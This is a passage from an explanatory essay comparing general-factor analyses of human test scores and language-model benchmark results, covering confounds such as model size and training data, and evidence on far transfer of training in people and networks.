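Thomson's demonstration used ten imaginary tests and 145 dice, with no die counting towards more than five tests. Thomson and some students threw the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and applied Spearman's criterion to the totals. A perfect match to a general factor scores 1, and the dice scored 1.04. A score above 1 is possible because the criterion includes a correction for chance. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to tell these correlations from those of a real general factor. He concluded only that the mathematics leaves open whether general ability exists.

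The question is still open. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of the two accounts and finds them "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that if Thomson's small abilities can help with any test, they are just general ability cut into pieces. The objection is partly right, because someone with more of the eight abilities in the table will tend to do better on all four tests, and that total is a real and useful fact about the person. But no single improvement would raise every score. For example, strengthening ability 1 would help with tests A, C and D but not B. Correlations can't distinguish many small abilities from one general ability, but an experiment that changes one ability could.

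### General factors in language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next token). They concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic".

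Most later studies report one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac used models from a public repository, and nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied models that had only been pre-trained. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) followed major releases up to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten well-known benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) applied the method to creativity.

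| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by one, about 97% by three |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one |
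| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 82% by one |

Most of these shares are larger than the 40 to 50 percent typical for people. But the four imaginary tests gave 75 percent with no general ability, so a high percentage can't show that a model has one.

The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-token prediction, and models trained to follow instructions did worse on these (a correlation of −0.50) but better on reasoning (0.44). A set of tests that leaves out next-token prediction can't detect that trade-off. Their sample was small and their three-factor model fitted it poorly, though a second method, better suited to small samples, found nearly the same three groups. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance, but two more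 are stronger than random data would produce.

A single factor fitted Ilić and Gignac's data badly, so they settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They named the general factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. Psychologists distinguish intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from achievement, which is what a person has already learned. Law, medicine and history questions mostly test achievement, and a model may have been trained on the relevant textbooks many times. Ilić and Gignac had no good test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and none of spatial ability, so they left open whether they had measured intelligence or achievement. Chollet similarly distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it.

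### Other reasons why scores rise together

If people aged 3 to 30 all took the same ten tests, every test would correlate strongly with every other, mostly because of age. Samples of language models have the same problem because they mix small models with large ones and old models with new ones.

Like age, model size and computing power can make scores on different tests rise together. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues' main component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of weights, and all three of Burnell and colleagues' factors rose with model size. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with computing power and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49, about as strongly as human tests do. More computing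 power may well produce a general ability, but it could equally improve each separate skill.

Krakauer tested how much of the factor comes from newer models being better at everything. Subtracting each benchmark's trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor, but models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size, which may explain some of the rest.

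Training data is harder to rule out as the reason some models score higher than others, because developers differ in how much text they collect and how well they clean it. A better selection of web pages improves a model's scores in history, law and mathematics all at once. Developers also tune their models for the same well-known benchmarks, as Krakauer points out, so a company with more resources can raise all those scores together.

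Many of the models are also closely related. Of the 29 models Burnell and colleagues studied, 21 came from three companies, including four sizes of GPT-3 and five of its successor, InstructGPT. Treating related models as independent makes a result look more certain than it is and may inflate the correlations. To reduce this problem, Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, and they found similar results in two larger samples. However, their last filter compared names and sizes, so two models derived from the same model could both remain if their names were different enough.

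The tests themselves also raise the correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its strong factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Benchmarks also contain hundreds or thousands of questions, more than a person could answer without getting tired, so their scores are more reliable than those of human tests and correlate more strongly. The average correlation among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests was 0.63, compared with 0.73 among all twelve.

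*AGC-Bench* removed the influence of reasoning scores from its creativity factor, which should have weakened the factor if it reflected only general reasoning. The factor still explained 77 percent of the variance. Either creativity is largely separate from reasoning, which would mean there are at least two broad abilities, or something else, such as model size, raises all the creativity scores.

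Krakauer sees specialization beneath the general factor because most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once that factor is removed. Much of that negative correlation follows from the method itself. When five tests contribute almost equally to the first component, what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. Krakauer got −0.24. The newest models give a better hint of specialization, though there are only four of them, too few to settle anything. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among the four from after September 2024.

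Nearly all these tests use text, so they also don't show whether a model that is better at language is better at photographs or proteins. Comparing copies of one network trained on different texts would remove most of the confounds. Even then, a positive correlation between gains on ListOps and on photographs could come from several separate skills that the tasks share in different combinations, as in Thomson's example.

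### Transfer in people

If a single ability lay behind all test scores, and practice could strengthen it, practice on one test should help with all the others. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that learning carries over from one task to another only as far as the two share elements. On their view, geometry should help with calculus, but Latin grammar should not. This is close to Thomson's idea, which explains correlations between tests by the parts they share.

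*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 21,968 participants who had trained their working memory, learned music or chess, or played video games, along with their control groups. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.19 standard deviations after corrections, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The corrected effect on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, was zero.

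In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala report far-transfer effects of 0.04 to 0.19 for the various programmes before two corrections and −0.03 to 0.02 after them. One correction was for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The other limited the analysis to studies with an active control group, whose members spend the time on another demanding activity and so have similar reasons to expect an improvement. As with networks trained from scratch, a better control removed much of the apparent gain.

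Some researchers think a single average hides the cases where transfer succeeds. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) describes nine dimensions on which transfer can be near or far, including the field of knowledge, the modality, the time elapsed and whether the learner has to recognize unprompted that the old skill applies. They call it "misguided" to estimate one effect size for all far transfer. By their scheme, GPT-2's transfer from text to photographs is far in field and modality, but it doesn't require the network to recognize that its earlier learning is relevant, because fine-tuning adapts the network to the task.

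Gobet and Sala disagree with researchers who expect some programmes to work. They argue that the results vary no more than chance would predict, whereas programmes that work should stand out from ones that don't, and none did. This is convincing for the kinds of training they covered, which are mostly short, but it doesn't show that years of schooling have no broad effects.

The human results fit both Spearman's account and Thomson's. Memory and reasoning scores correlate, so on either account, training that strengthened whatever the two share should have improved both. Working-memory training evidently improved something more specific, such as methods for doing memory tasks. A correlation between two tests is therefore a poor predictor of whether training on one will help with the other.

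The same is true of language models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. Yet in Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems lowered most of its other scores, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised them. The outcome therefore depended on what the training changed inside the model, which a table of correlations can't show.

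### Generality without far transfer

We call people generally intelligent even though training them in one thing rarely makes them better at something unrelated, so general intelligence does not require far transfer from training. If pre-training on text did not help with protein folds, that would not show that language models lack general intelligence, just as being average at Latin does not show that a chess player lacks it.

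People seem to be general because they can learn chess, music and calculus, each from its own lessons. Sala and colleagues favour the view that people who excel in several fields learn each one faster than others do and don't carry much skill between them.

Comparing people with networks is complicated because the adults in training studies had already learned a language and spent years at school, while GPT-2's control started from random weights. An adult who takes up chess is more like a pre-trained model that gets a second round of training. Early learning might help people with almost everything they do later, and studies of adults who take up working-memory exercises would not detect this. So the human evidence shows that general intelligence doesn't require far transfer from later, specialized training, but we can learn little from it about how much a first education contributes.

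The machine results suggest that far transfer would not be sufficient for general intelligence. Even pre-training on random symbols, which contain nothing to learn, helped small networks control simulated bodies. If far transfer were sufficient, GPT-2 would have a better claim to general intelligence than a music student, because training on text helped it with flattened photographs, whereas music lessons give people no measurable gain in distant abilities.
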